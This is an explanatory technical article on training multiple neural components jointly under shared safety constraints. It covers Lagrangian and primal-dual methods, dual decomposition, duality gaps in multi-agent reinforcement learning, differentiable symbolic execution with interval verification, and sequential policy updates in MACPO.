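# Training several learned components together under shared safety constraints

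## The problem and the mathematics it uses

Many AI systems contain more than one trained part. For example, a warehouse may run a fleet of robots, each with its own controller; a program may call several neural networks; or one language model may draft answers while another reviews them. The safety of such a system often depends on how the parts interact, so a developer who trains and tests each part alone can miss failures. Researchers in control engineering, reinforcement learning and language-model alignment have responded by training the parts together under a safety requirement that applies to the whole system. Their methods look different, but many use constrained optimisation, a branch of mathematics much older than deep learning.

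A component is a part of a system with its own trainable parameters, such as a robot's controller, a classifier or a language model. A joint constraint is a safety requirement on the whole system's behaviour that no component can guarantee alone.

Two self-driving cars may reach a junction at the same moment on crossing roads. Either car can safely drive on if the other waits. If a developer has trained each car in traffic that always gives way, each has learned to drive on and finished training with a clean record. When the two meet, they collide. Safety requires that at most one car is in the junction at a time. A car that has to cross eventually cannot guarantee this by itself, because it also depends on the other car. Training both cars always to wait would prevent collisions, but neither would ever cross. The problem also arises outside traffic. For instance, researchers have found that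 individually aligned language models can form an unsafe team.

In general, with θ₁, …, θₙ for the parameters of n components, the problem is:

minimise f(θ₁, …, θₙ) subject to C(θ₁, …, θₙ) ≤ d

The loss f measures how badly the system does its job. The cost C measures its unsafe behaviour, and the limit d is the largest cost the developer allows. The problem is difficult because C depends on all the parameters at once. If both f and C could be split into separate parts, each depending on one component's parameters, each component could train alone and the results could be combined directly.

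### What the limit applies to, and when

"Cost at most d" can mean several things, because the same system behaves differently from run to run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common versions of this constraint, which differ mainly in whether the limit applies to an average, to a probability or to every possible run.

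Suppose two robot fleets each work a long series of shifts. Fleet A causes one scrape every shift. Fleet B has no contact in 99 of every 100 shifts, but causes a pile-up with 100 scrapes in the other. Both average one scrape per shift, so both satisfy a limit of one on the expected cost. Only fleet B satisfies a rule that the probability of any contact during a shift must stay below 5%, and only fleet A satisfies a rule that no shift may have more than one scrape. None of these rules is correct in general. But a reader told only that a system "satisfied its safety constraint" can't tell which fleet it resembles without knowing which kind of rule was used.

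Most algorithms use the expected version, in large part because it is convenient. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so a developer can add the two and optimise the sum with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. A limit on the probability of ever being unsafe is much harder to optimise directly. Wachi and colleagues explain that researchers often replace it with a stricter limit on the expected number of unsafe moments, which is never less than the probability that at least one occurs.

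*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to build a constraint. For a system that runs for T+1 time steps and should have at most a probability δ of ever being unsafe, it assigns 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one. Over a whole run, these values add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If their expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of having any. The converse is false. A robot that becomes unsafe in 1% of its runs, and stays unsafe for ten steps each time, has an expected count of 0.1 unsafe steps. With δ = 0.01, it meets the original requirement, but its expected count is ten times what the constraint allows.

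"Worst case" is ambiguous too. Wachi and colleagues use "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, for constraints that must hold in every run, either on the total cost or at every step. In other work, the worst case ranges over all inputs to a program, or over all the ways a model of the environment might be wrong.

*Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* (Jin, Mou and Pappas, 2021) distinguishes "at-convergence" safety, where only the finished system must satisfy the constraint, from "in-progress" safety, where every intermediate version must satisfy it too. In-progress safety matters more for a robot that learns on a factory floor than for one trained in a simulator, where crashes only use up computing time. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats constraints that must hold almost surely even during training, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as applications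 that need them.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

For systems that act over time, the standard form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent's policy π, usually a neural network, maps the current state to a probability for each action. The constrained version adds a cost c for each step and a limit d on the expected total:

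maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, and the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Discounting is routine for rewards, but a limit on discounted costs restricts late accidents less than early ones. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps into a run counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

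With several agents, aₜ becomes a list with one action per agent. Each agent usually draws its own action without seeing what the others draw, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities.

### Penalties and multipliers

The obvious way to train under a constraint is to add the cost C to the loss f with a fixed weight w and minimise f + wC. This needs no new methods, and developers do it routinely. Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, trained a driving network this way in a car simulator, penalising it for steering towards a road edge when it was already close to that edge. Raising the weight improved both accuracy and safety up to a point, after which training got worse because the rules had become too strict to enforce. For a related method in the same paper, they proposed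 finding the weight by grid search, which tries many values.

The weighted sum f + wC omits the limit d. The weight w sets the rate at which performance is traded for safety, but it doesn't directly specify the resulting level of safety. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes fixed weights a poor default for non-negotiable requirements. Part of their argument concerns accountability. Raising d visibly relaxes a safety requirement, while lowering w also relaxes it but looks like routine tuning.

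The alternative keeps d and lets the weight adjust itself. The Lagrangian of the problem is

f(θ) + λ·(C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0

where θ stands for all the parameters together and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Imagine a game in which one player picks θ to make this expression small and the other then picks λ to make it large. If C exceeds d, the second player can push the expression up without bound by raising λ. If C is within the limit, the best the second player can do is make the added term zero. So the first player's best move is to respect the limit and then minimise f, which is the original problem.

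Primal-dual training plays this game in small steps. It alternates between two updates:

θ ← θ − α·∇[f(θ) + λC(θ)]

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(θ) − d))

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and α and η are step sizes. The first line is ordinary training with λ as the penalty weight. The second raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, describes this scheme as the canonical first-order method for constrained Markov decision processes. Setting η = 0 gives a fixed penalty, as Ramirez and colleagues observe.

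They also compared the two on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, then used the same 20 numbers as values of the step size η. None of the weights produced an average of 70%. The 14 smallest gave 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes did produce the target average. There the multiplier method reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search between two neighbouring weights might well have found one that worked. Still, a badly chosen w changes the problem being solved, whereas a badly chosen η makes the solution slower or rougher.

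### A worked example with two components

Suppose two machines share an electrical circuit and draw power x₁ and x₂. Their combined reward is −(x₁ − 3)² − (x₂ − 2)², so the first machine works best at 3 and the second at 2. The circuit can carry 3 in total, which gives the joint constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3.

Trained separately, the machines settle at (3, 2) and draw a total of 5. If each machine is capped at 2, both run at their caps and the total draw of 4 still breaks the limit. Caps of 1.5 each are safe and give a total reward of −2.25 − 0.25 = −2.5. The best safe choice is (2, 1), with a reward of −2. The equal split scores 0.5 lower because the best division depends on what both machines need, which neither machine's reward captures on its own.

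Now write the Lagrangian, with the reward turned into a loss, and collect the terms:

[(x₁ − 3)² + λx₁] + [(x₂ − 2)² + λx₂] − 3λ

Each bracket involves only one machine. Once λ is fixed, the joint problem falls apart into two separate ones, and setting each derivative to zero gives x₁ = 3 − λ/2 and x₂ = 2 − λ/2. The total draw is 5 − λ, which equals 3 when λ = 2. That is the correct multiplier, but nobody has to know it in advance. Start at λ = 0, let each machine solve its own problem exactly, and update λ with step size η = 0.5:

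| λ | x₁ | x₂ | Total draw (limit 3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 | −1.125 |
| 1.75 | 2.125 | 1.125 | 3.25 | −1.531 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Each update halves the distance between λ and 2, so the machines approach the limit from above and exceed it at every step. After ten updates the excess is about 0.002, which is negligible in a simulation, but on real machines the excess in the early rows would have blown the fuse.

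The step size η also affects whether λ settles. With η = 1, λ reaches 2 in a single update. With η = 1.5, it overshoots to 3, then moves to 1.5 and 2.25 as it settles towards 2. With η = 2, it alternates between 0 and 4 indefinitely, and the total draw alternates between 5 and 1. The draw averages exactly 3, but the circuit is still overloaded each time it reaches 5. If no safe choice exists, for example because each machine needs at least 2 to run, λ keeps growing. Ramirez and colleagues treat a multiplier that never stops rising as a useful warning sign that no safe choice exists.

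The procedure in the table is dual decomposition. *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Boyd, Parikh and colleagues, 2011) traces the general idea to Everett in the early 1960s. A coordinator broadcasts λ, each component solves its own problem using that λ, and the coordinator gathers the resulting costs and updates λ. *Dual Decomposition* (Tibshirani) interprets λ as the price of a shared resource, which rises when the components together use too much and falls when they use too little, but never below zero. The first machine needs only this price, not the second machine's reward. This is the main attraction for large systems and for components that different organisations own.

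*Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) compares coordination by price with an older alternative, coordination by quota. Suppose the first machine has a quota t and the second has 3 − t. At the equal split, one more unit of power is worth 3 to the first machine and 1 to the second (these are the multipliers on their separate quotas), so the coordinator shifts some quota to the first. With a step size of 1/8, t moves from 1.5 to 1.75 to 1.875 and on towards 2, while the reward rises from −2.5 to −2.125 to −2.031. The total power never exceeds the limit of 3, whereas with prices the intermediate answers can exceed it. This makes quotas look safer, provided each component can keep exactly to its quota at every step. A machine with a dial can do this easily, but there is no such assurance for a neural network whose use of the shared limit has to be estimated from test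 runs.

A third option, used by Jin and colleagues, is to add a barrier term to the loss, which in this example would be −ε·ln(3 − x₁ − x₂). The term grows without bound as the total approaches 3, so an optimiser that starts at a safe point stays safe as long as no step jumps past the limit. The optimum draws about 2.59 in total with ε = 1 and about 2.95 with ε = 0.1, and it approaches (2, 1) from the safe side as ε shrinks. However, because the logarithm contains both x₁ and x₂, the problem no longer splits into one piece per machine.

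### What changes when the components are neural networks

The example behaves well because it is convex, meaning that its loss is shaped like a bowl and its constraint leaves a region without dents or holes. For convex problems that leave some room inside the limit, there is always a multiplier at which minimising the Lagrangian gives the same value as the constrained problem. This is called strong duality, and any difference between the two values is called the duality gap. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives strong duality as the condition under which primal-dual training reaches the constrained solution. Neural networks are not convex, which weakens the guarantee in more than one way.

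A problem with one variable shows how fixed weights can fail. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5 (or some other limit between 0 and 1). The solution is x = π/6, where the loss is about 0.87. A fixed weight w turns this into minimising cos x + w·sin x. The minimum is at π/2 for any w below 1, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit, and at 0 for any w above 1, where sin x is 0 but the loss is at its maximum of 1. No weight gives a solution in between, even the theoretically correct multiplier, because the trade-off curve between cos x and sin x bulges away from the origin and minimising a weighted sum can reach only its ends.

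Plain primal-dual updates do not converge here either. On a convex trade-off curve the updates settle at the limit, but on a concave one they oscillate around it (Pedro, 2023, *Constrained Optimization for Neural Networks*). The usual remedy is damping, such as an extra penalty on the squared violation. With enough damping, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at all eight limits they tried.

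Damping improves convergence, but the problem can no longer be split among the components, which Tibshirani lists as the method's disadvantage. In the circuit example, the square of x₁ + x₂ − 3 contains the product x₁x₂, so the first machine's best choice now depends on the second's. The components can partly work around this by taking turns, each solving its own problem while the others stay fixed, or by taking small gradient steps using the most recent total.

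Developers don't know C(θ) exactly during training, so they estimate it from a batch of examples or a handful of runs. These estimates are noisy, so λ tends to fluctuate instead of settling. Some reinforcement learning methods therefore use trust-region updates, which limit how far one step may move a policy so that local estimates stay accurate. A constraint that holds on the training data may also fail on new data. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this and add that fixed penalties generalise no better.

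For a single agent, however, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. For any two policies, the proof uses a third that visits each state and takes each action with exactly the average of their frequencies, and so earns the average of their rewards and incurs the average of their costs. The highest achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the allowed cost. If a neural network can approximate every policy to within some error, the loss from using the network is proportional to that error. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks mostly output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action distribution, so they cannot approximate every policy. The convergence proof for their algorithm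 also assumes that an ordinary reinforcement learning method can nearly solve the problem for each λ.

The mixing argument fails when several agents act independently, as the two cars at the junction show. Suppose they meet many times, and car 1 drives on with probability p and car 2 with probability q. The goal is to minimise the probability of a collision, on condition that each car drives on in at least half the meetings. A traffic light that alternates between them would achieve this with no collisions. Without a light, the cars cannot coordinate their random choices, so the collision probability is pq. The best they can do is p = q = ½, with a collision in a quarter of the meetings.

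Adding multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ for the two crossing requirements gives pq + λ₁(½ − p) + λ₂(½ − q). This is linear in p for fixed q and linear in q for fixed p, so at least one minimum has each car either always going or always waiting. When the multipliers are equal and lie between 0 and 1, the minima are "car 1 always goes, car 2 always waits" and the reverse, both with value 0. No other multipliers give a higher minimum, and the true optimum is ¼, so the duality gap is ¼. Training that solves for the best policies at each multiplier value will switch between lopsided arrangements and never find the even one. Adding the traffic light closes the gap, but at equal multipliers between 0 and 1, both lopsided arrangements still have the same value as fair alternation. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that even with no duality gap, the best multiplier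 may be uninformative about the best policy.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such gaps can occur in cooperative multi-agent problems generally, with an example where the gap is ¾. They trace the cause to the product form of the joint policy: the independence of the agents adds quadratic conditions to what would otherwise be a linear programme, and there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for problems of that kind. (Uncertainty about the environment can have a similar effect even for one agent. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a worst-case constraint over several possible environments creates a gap, which vanishes once the environment is known.)

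In primal-dual training, the duality gap weakens the safety guarantee. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the bound on lost reward shrinks towards zero as training continues, but the bound on constraint violation shrinks only to twice the duality gap. They also propose an algorithm that works on the policies directly and avoids the duality gap, but it has a different error term, which arises when agents evaluate their actions separately. In one of their constructed problems, the primal-dual method always produces policies that break the constraint, while the direct method converges to the optimum. In another, the results are reversed.

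## Neural networks inside one program: safety checked over all inputs

In the two-machine example, a meter measured the cost. When neural networks sit inside ordinary code, the cost is harder to compute and much harder to differentiate, because an "if" statement can send two nearly identical inputs down different paths. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) proposed a way to train such networks under a safety requirement on the whole program. Its method, Differentiable Symbolic Execution (DSE), follows ranges of values through the code instead of single values, so one pass covers infinitely many inputs.

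Researchers had already used ranges to train single networks. The best-known method, DIFFAI, which Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced in 2018, computes a worst-case loss over a small region around each training input. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) used it to train a 34-layer image classifier to be provably robust to small changes in an image. Such robustness is a property of one network, but whether a room overheats depends on the networks in its thermostat, the code that switches between them and the physics of the room.

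Yang and Chaudhuri illustrate the difficulty with a program of a few lines:

```
y = network(x)            (x is anywhere from −5 to 5)
if y ≤ 1:   z = x + 10
otherwise:  z = x − 5
assert z ≤ 1
```

The first branch always breaks the assertion and the other never does, so the program is safe only if the network's output stays above 1 for every x in the range.

### The problem and the game

The training problem is:

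minimise Q(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ 0

Q is the data loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from its training examples. Each run of the program has a safety loss, the sum of how far each state lies outside its safe region. C, the worst-case safety loss, is the largest such sum over all possible starting points. These distances are never negative, so C is zero exactly when every run is safe, up to a fixed maximum length. Requiring C to be zero is much stricter than limiting expected cost.

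Yang and Chaudhuri turn the problem into the game from the previous section, with the Lagrangian Q + λC and a cap on λ. The player who picks the parameters may also choose a mixture of several complete sets of parameters, from which the program draws one at random at the start of each run. Mixing handles trade-off curves like the one between cos x and sin x, because randomizing between two points can achieve any average of them. In each round, the algorithm finds the best parameters for the current λ, adds them to an evenly weighted mixture and updates λ. It stops when the gap between the two players' best responses is below a small tolerance, and returns the set of parameters with the most weight in the mixture.

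The mixture is less useful when the limit is exactly zero. Since C can't be negative, the mixture's average C is zero only if every set of parameters in it is safe, and then any one of them would do. If the algorithm stops at a small positive average instead, safety depends on which set it returns, because a set with C = 5 and a 1% share of the mixture adds only 0.05 to the average.

The experiments may not have used the game. The paper's appendix gives the loss in each training iteration as Q plus the safety loss, so the safety loss has a fixed weight of 1. If the experiments used this loss, their results are evidence for the safety loss but not for the adaptive multiplier.

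### From intervals to a gradient

DSE builds on symbolic execution, a standard technique for analysing a program by following sets of values along its paths. Here the sets are intervals. Suppose one unit in a network computes 2x − 1 and x lies in [−5, 5]. The interval's centre moves from 0 to −1 and its half-width grows from 5 to 10, so the result lies in [−11, 9]. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this into [0, 9]. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives an interval that contains every output the network can produce, and possibly some that it can't.

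Suppose this procedure puts y in [−2, 2] for the example program. The interval contains the threshold 1, so there are two paths. If y is in [−2, 1], z is in [5, 15] and every value of z breaks the assertion. If y is in (1, 2], z is in [−10, 0] and every value is safe.

An ordinary gradient doesn't help here, because the network's output only determines which formula for z runs and doesn't appear in either formula. A slight change to a weight leaves z unchanged unless it moves y across 1, in which case z jumps by 15.

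DSE avoids this problem by giving each path a probability proportional to the length of its interval. The unsafe path covers 3 of the 4 units between −2 and 2, so its probability is 0.75, and the safe path has the remaining 0.25. DSE calculates these probabilities as if y were spread evenly over its interval, whatever the network really does with its inputs, so they are not the chances of an accident. DSE uses them to give training a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters.

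Each path also needs a loss. In the implementation, an interval that overlaps the safe region scores the fraction of its length that lies outside. An interval entirely outside scores 1 plus its distance from the safe region. So [5, 15] scores 1 + 4 = 5, because its nearest point is 4 above the limit, and the safe path scores 0. The approximate safety loss, C#, is the expected score:

C# = 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75

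Training uses C# in place of the worst case. Their values can differ widely. For example, if the network sends x = 5 down the unsafe branch, z is 15, which is 14 over the limit. But if C# is exactly zero, no path with nonzero probability contains an unsafe state, which proves the program safe.

The gradient of C# has two terms. With U for a path's loss and p for its probability, it is:

∇C# = E[∇U] + E[U · ∇log p]

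Following the E[∇U] term makes the paths themselves safer, while following the E[U · ∇log p] term makes unsafe paths less likely, with a stronger effect on worse paths. REINFORCE, an estimator from reinforcement learning, has only the probability term because it is derived under the assumption that the parameters do not directly affect a path's score. In a program they often do, for example when a network sets a heater's power.

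In the example, E[∇U] is zero, so only the probabilities guide training. If the network's output interval is [a, b], the unsafe path has probability (1 − a)/(b − a), which falls as either end rises. Shifting the interval from [−2, 2] to [−1, 3] lowers C# from 3.75 to 2.5, and shifting it to [0, 4] lowers C# to 1.25. Once the whole interval is above 1, the unsafe path disappears. Stretching the interval from [−2, 2] to [−2, 10] also lowers C# to 1.25 but removes no unsafe outputs, so a lower C# does not always mean a safer program.

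The original DIFFAI doesn't handle general "if" statements, so Yang and Chaudhuri built an extended version, DIFFAI+, as a baseline. It follows both branches and merges the results into one interval that covers both. Here that gives z in [−10, 15], an interval of length 25, of which 14, or 56%, is unsafe. The figure stays at 56% however the network's output changes, as long as the output's interval straddles 1. The gradient is therefore zero and can't guide training. DIFFAI+ also splits the starting range into 100 pieces to tighten its intervals, but splitting doesn't create a gradient where a network only chooses between branches.

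They tested this on five tiny programs, with networks of about 33,000, 500,000 and 2 million parameters, training on the safety loss alone. In one program, the network picks the branch and each branch assigns a constant. A separate checker proved all of this program's paths safe after DSE training and none after DIFFAI+ training. In another program, training could reach safety by adjusting a value within one branch, and both methods succeeded completely. The gap between the methods therefore comes from the branches rather than from a general weakness in how DIFFAI handles networks. Training took about 20 seconds at every network size.

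### Several networks with one safety loss

The derivation above assumes that only one network in the program is trainable. When there are several, Yang and Chaudhuri interleave the gradient updates to them. Each network's data loss depends only on its own training examples. The safety loss comes from running the whole program on intervals, so it depends on every network and gives each one a gradient. Unlike dual decomposition, where a machine needs only a Lagrange multiplier, this method needs one developer with access to all the networks and the code around them.

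Two of the four larger case studies have two networks each. In Thermostat, a room starts between 60 and 64 degrees and must stay between 55 and 83 for 20 steps. While the heater is off, a cooling network decides whether to switch it on. While it is on, a heating network decides whether to leave it on and how strongly to heat. The program branches two ways at every step, so it has 2²⁰ possible paths, about a million. The training examples come from a provably safe, hand-written controller.

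In Racetrack, two vehicles each have their own network, which chooses among three moves at each of 20 steps. Neither vehicle may hit a wall or the other vehicle. A path planner generated the training examples.

After training, a sound checker split the starting range into 10,000 small boxes and followed each through the program. The table shows the share of the resulting paths that the checker proved safe.

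| Training examples | Thermostat, DSE | Thermostat, DIFFAI+ | Racetrack, DSE | Racetrack, DIFFAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99% | 28% | 66% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 46% | 99% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 80% | 99% | 0% |

Yang and Chaudhuri also trained the networks on data alone, with no safety loss. On Thermostat, this baseline needed at least 5,000 examples to reach 80%, and it reached about 95% with 10,000. (They also report 95% for DIFFAI+ at that size, but list 80% in their table.) On Racetrack, the baseline failed at every size. Training for safety reduced accuracy only slightly. With 10,000 examples, DSE and DIFFAI+ had the same test data loss on both tasks, although DSE fitted the training data less closely on Racetrack.

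The networks were tiny, with 4,933 parameters for Thermostat and 4,547 for Racetrack. DSE took less than an hour to train on Thermostat and around 13 hours on Racetrack, compared with more than 90 minutes and more than 17 hours for DIFFAI+.

Racetrack is the better test of joint safety because more data could not solve it. The path planner accounted for the walls but not the other vehicle, so each recorded route avoids the walls, but two routes picked at random may cross. More examples, even ten thousand, help a network learn to avoid the walls but not the other vehicle. Information about the other vehicle enters training only through the safety loss, which is computed from both vehicles' positions.

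Each network also receives only its own vehicle's position when the program runs, so neither vehicle can react to the other. They avoid collisions because training gave them compatible routes, much as one car at the junction might always wait. Replacing either network later would invalidate the safety check for both.

The safety loss can also make up for unsafe examples. In a further test where 45% of the thermostat examples were unsafe, DSE still reached 99%, while training on data alone reached 20% with 200 examples and 59% with 10,000. In a case study where one network steers an aircraft away from another aircraft, 49% of the examples were unsafe. DSE reached 100%, while training on data alone fell from 32% to 0% as the number of examples rose from 150 to 7,500.

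### Where the method falls short

A result of 99% does not satisfy the constraint C ≤ 0, which requires 100%. The remaining 1% may be harmless, since a failed proof doesn't show that the program is unsafe, but someone would have to check it before relying on the program.

A training loss of zero doesn't prove that a program is safe either. A program can have too many paths to enumerate, so DSE samples 50 of them for each starting interval and averages their losses. A set of 50 will miss a path that has probability 0.001 about 95% of the time. In one of the tiny programs, the interval for the unsafe branch became too short to sample, so training reached a safety loss of zero, but the checker later proved only 70% to 78% of the paths safe. The separate check after training is essential because it doesn't sample, so it can't overlook a rare path.

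The checker has the opposite fault, in that it can fail to prove a safe program safe. It never passes an unsafe one, provided its code and the program's model of the world are correct. It can fail because intervals don't record the relationships between variables. Suppose two hidden units both compute x + 5, for x in [−5, 5], and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts both units in [0, 10] and their difference in [−10, 10]. In Racetrack, both vehicles start from the same x, somewhere between 5 and 6, but the intervals don't record that the two values are equal, even at the start. Over a loop of 20 steps, such errors can build up.

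In a test with a cart balancing a pole, Yang and Chaudhuri ran each trained controller from 100 sampled starting points, and the pole stayed within its limits every time, whichever training method they had used. But the checker proved only 78% of the paths safe for DSE, 67% for training on data alone and 62% for DIFFAI+. The tables therefore partly measure how easy a network is to verify, which is useful to know but isn't the same as how safe it is.

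Smaller starting boxes give tighter intervals, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of variables. The cart has four variables, so splitting each into 20 pieces gives 160,000 boxes.

More precise intervals can also make DSE worse at learning. If an interval lies entirely within one branch, that branch has probability 1, and the gradient no longer pushes towards the other branch. When Yang and Chaudhuri narrowed the thermostat's starting range from 4 degrees to 0.1, DSE did no better than training on data alone, reaching 33% with 200 examples and 100% with 10,000. With a loop of 40 steps instead of 20, it reached 36% with 200 examples and 99% with 10,000. The intervals must be wide enough to overlap more than one branch during training, but narrow enough to prove safety afterwards. Yang and Chaudhuri leave finding a good compromise to future work.

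They also report a test with convolutional layers, but all its numbers, including the losses, match those from the narrow-range thermostat test. This looks like a copying error, so the test adds little evidence.

### Later work and its scale

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), later renamed *Canopy*, is the most direct successor and takes on a narrower task. It applies interval checks to congestion control, which sets how much data a computer may have in transit across a network at once. It builds on Orca, a controller in which a conventional algorithm proposes an amount and a neural network can multiply it by anything from a quarter to four. The main requirement is that the controller should not send more when recent delays have been long, or less when they have been short.

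During reinforcement learning, a verifier computes the interval of possible responses to a range of delays. The controller earns extra reward according to how much of that interval meets the requirement. Yang and colleagues keep the original method's worst-case loss but replace its adaptive mixture with a fixed weight on the verifier's reward, which was 0.25 in their best model.

Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units. To evaluate it, they split the range of delays into 50 pieces at each step and counted how many the verifier could certify. On average, it certified 54% to 69% of the pieces for long delays and 67% to 75% for short ones, compared with 24% to 44% and 14% to 43% for Orca. In practice the controller also kept queues shorter, with 95th-percentile delays 29% to 78% below Orca's on links with large buffers. However, a controller certified for two-thirds of cases still has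 no worst-case guarantee. The checks also cover one decision by one network, not a long run of a program with several networks.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) replaced the intervals with bounds that track linear relationships between variables. They used these bounds to train robot controllers and networks that predict how a robot will move. Their training loss also penalizes the total width of the set of states the robot might reach. On tasks with a quadrotor drone and a robot pushing an object, this penalty made the sets much tighter with only a slight loss of accuracy. An existing tool based on intervals returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of their quadrotor tests.

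Their largest test had six drones, linked as if by springs, with 72 variables. The computation covered 100 time steps in about 0.2 seconds, and the bounds on position were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from dense sampling. Splitting this system into boxes as in the cart experiment, with 20 pieces per variable, would take 20⁷² boxes. The test measured only the analysis and involved no training.

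The bounds still loosen over time. When Shen and Chou followed a drone's neural controller for up to five times as long as in their main tests, 42% of the runs ended with infinitely large sets. Splitting the most critical variables reduced this to 24%. Any guarantee applies only to the model of the robot's motion, which may itself be learned. Because the method works on equations of motion, it doesn't address the branching code that DSE was designed for.

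Checks of a single network after training now work at a far larger scale. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran DeepPoly, a precise analysis of this kind, on an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. In their tests, earlier DeepPoly tools completed networks of at most about 968,000 neurons. But a classifier runs once on each image, while a controller runs repeatedly on the results of its own actions, so any looseness in the bounds computed for one step carries into the next. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical size for checking neural controllers in this way at hundreds of neurons, and calls direct checks of motion planners with millions of neurons intractable. Progress on classifiers therefore may not carry over to programs with loops.

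Splitting up the proof avoids some of this compounding. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes the general scheme, which is to find a property of the network alone, prove that the network has it, and prove that the surrounding program is safe with any network that has it. A general theorem prover handles the code and the physics, so the specialised solver that handles the network never has to follow the network through a loop.

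*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to a simulated device that doses an antibiotic. The whole system must keep the drug's concentration from ever exceeding a safe level, however long treatment lasts. The property required of the network is that the current concentration plus the peak from the next dose stays within that level. If each dose peaks before the next is given, this property guarantees safety after any number of doses. Daggitt and colleagues trained a network on the property, verified it with a solver and proved the rest in about 1,200 lines. By contrast, the safety loss in DSE covers a fixed number of steps.

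Their network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, or about 9,000 parameters, so it is not much larger than those with weaker guarantees. The guarantee also depends on the solver, and Komendantskaya warns that even solvers designed to be exact can have bugs and rounding errors that undermine their proofs. Above all, someone has to find the right property by hand. In a program with several networks, they would also have to work out how much of the joint constraint each network must guarantee.

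## Robot controllers with separate limits: updates in turn and local multipliers

In some robot teams, all the robots share one reward, but each has its own cost function and its own limit, such as a cap on how often it may come close to a wall. The robots still depend on one another, because each one's actions change the situations that the others face next. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that runs a red light, which may endanger nobody at that moment but can disrupt traffic and cause accidents later.

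Their method, MACPO, aims to keep every agent within its limit throughout training as well as at the end. The problem is:

maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every agent i

Here π is the joint policy, J is the team's expected discounted reward, Jᵢ is agent i's expected discounted cost, and dᵢ is the limit on that cost. An agent can have several costs with separate limits, but one is enough to explain the method. At each step, agent i's cost depends on the current state and the agent's own action, so the other agents can affect it only by influencing the state.

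### Updating the agents one at a time

Agents that all update at once can undo each other's improvements. Suppose two robots carry a table and can turn left or right. They earn a reward of 1 if they turn the same way and 0 otherwise. Robot 1 turns left with probability 0.6 and robot 2 turns right with probability 0.6, so they match 48% of the time. If both update together, robot 1 switches to always turning right, because robot 2 usually does, and robot 2 switches to always turning left for the same reason. Either change alone would make them match 60% of the time, but with both changes they never match.

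If the robots update in turn, robot 1 switches to the right and the match rate rises to 60%. Robot 2 then takes this new policy into account and also chooses the right, so they match every time.

MACPO relies on an identity that makes this work in general. The advantage of an action is the amount by which it raises the expected reward above the current average. For two agents, the advantage of a joint action splits into two terms:

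A(a₁, a₂) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₁, a₂)

A₁(a₁) is the gain from agent 1's action while agent 2 keeps its old policy. A₂(a₁, a₂) is the further gain from agent 2's action, given agent 1's action. For the table, these gains are 0.12 and 0.4, which add up to the rise from 0.48 to 1. The identity holds for any number of agents and any reward function, because the intermediate values cancel. So if every agent in the sequence makes its term positive, the team improves.

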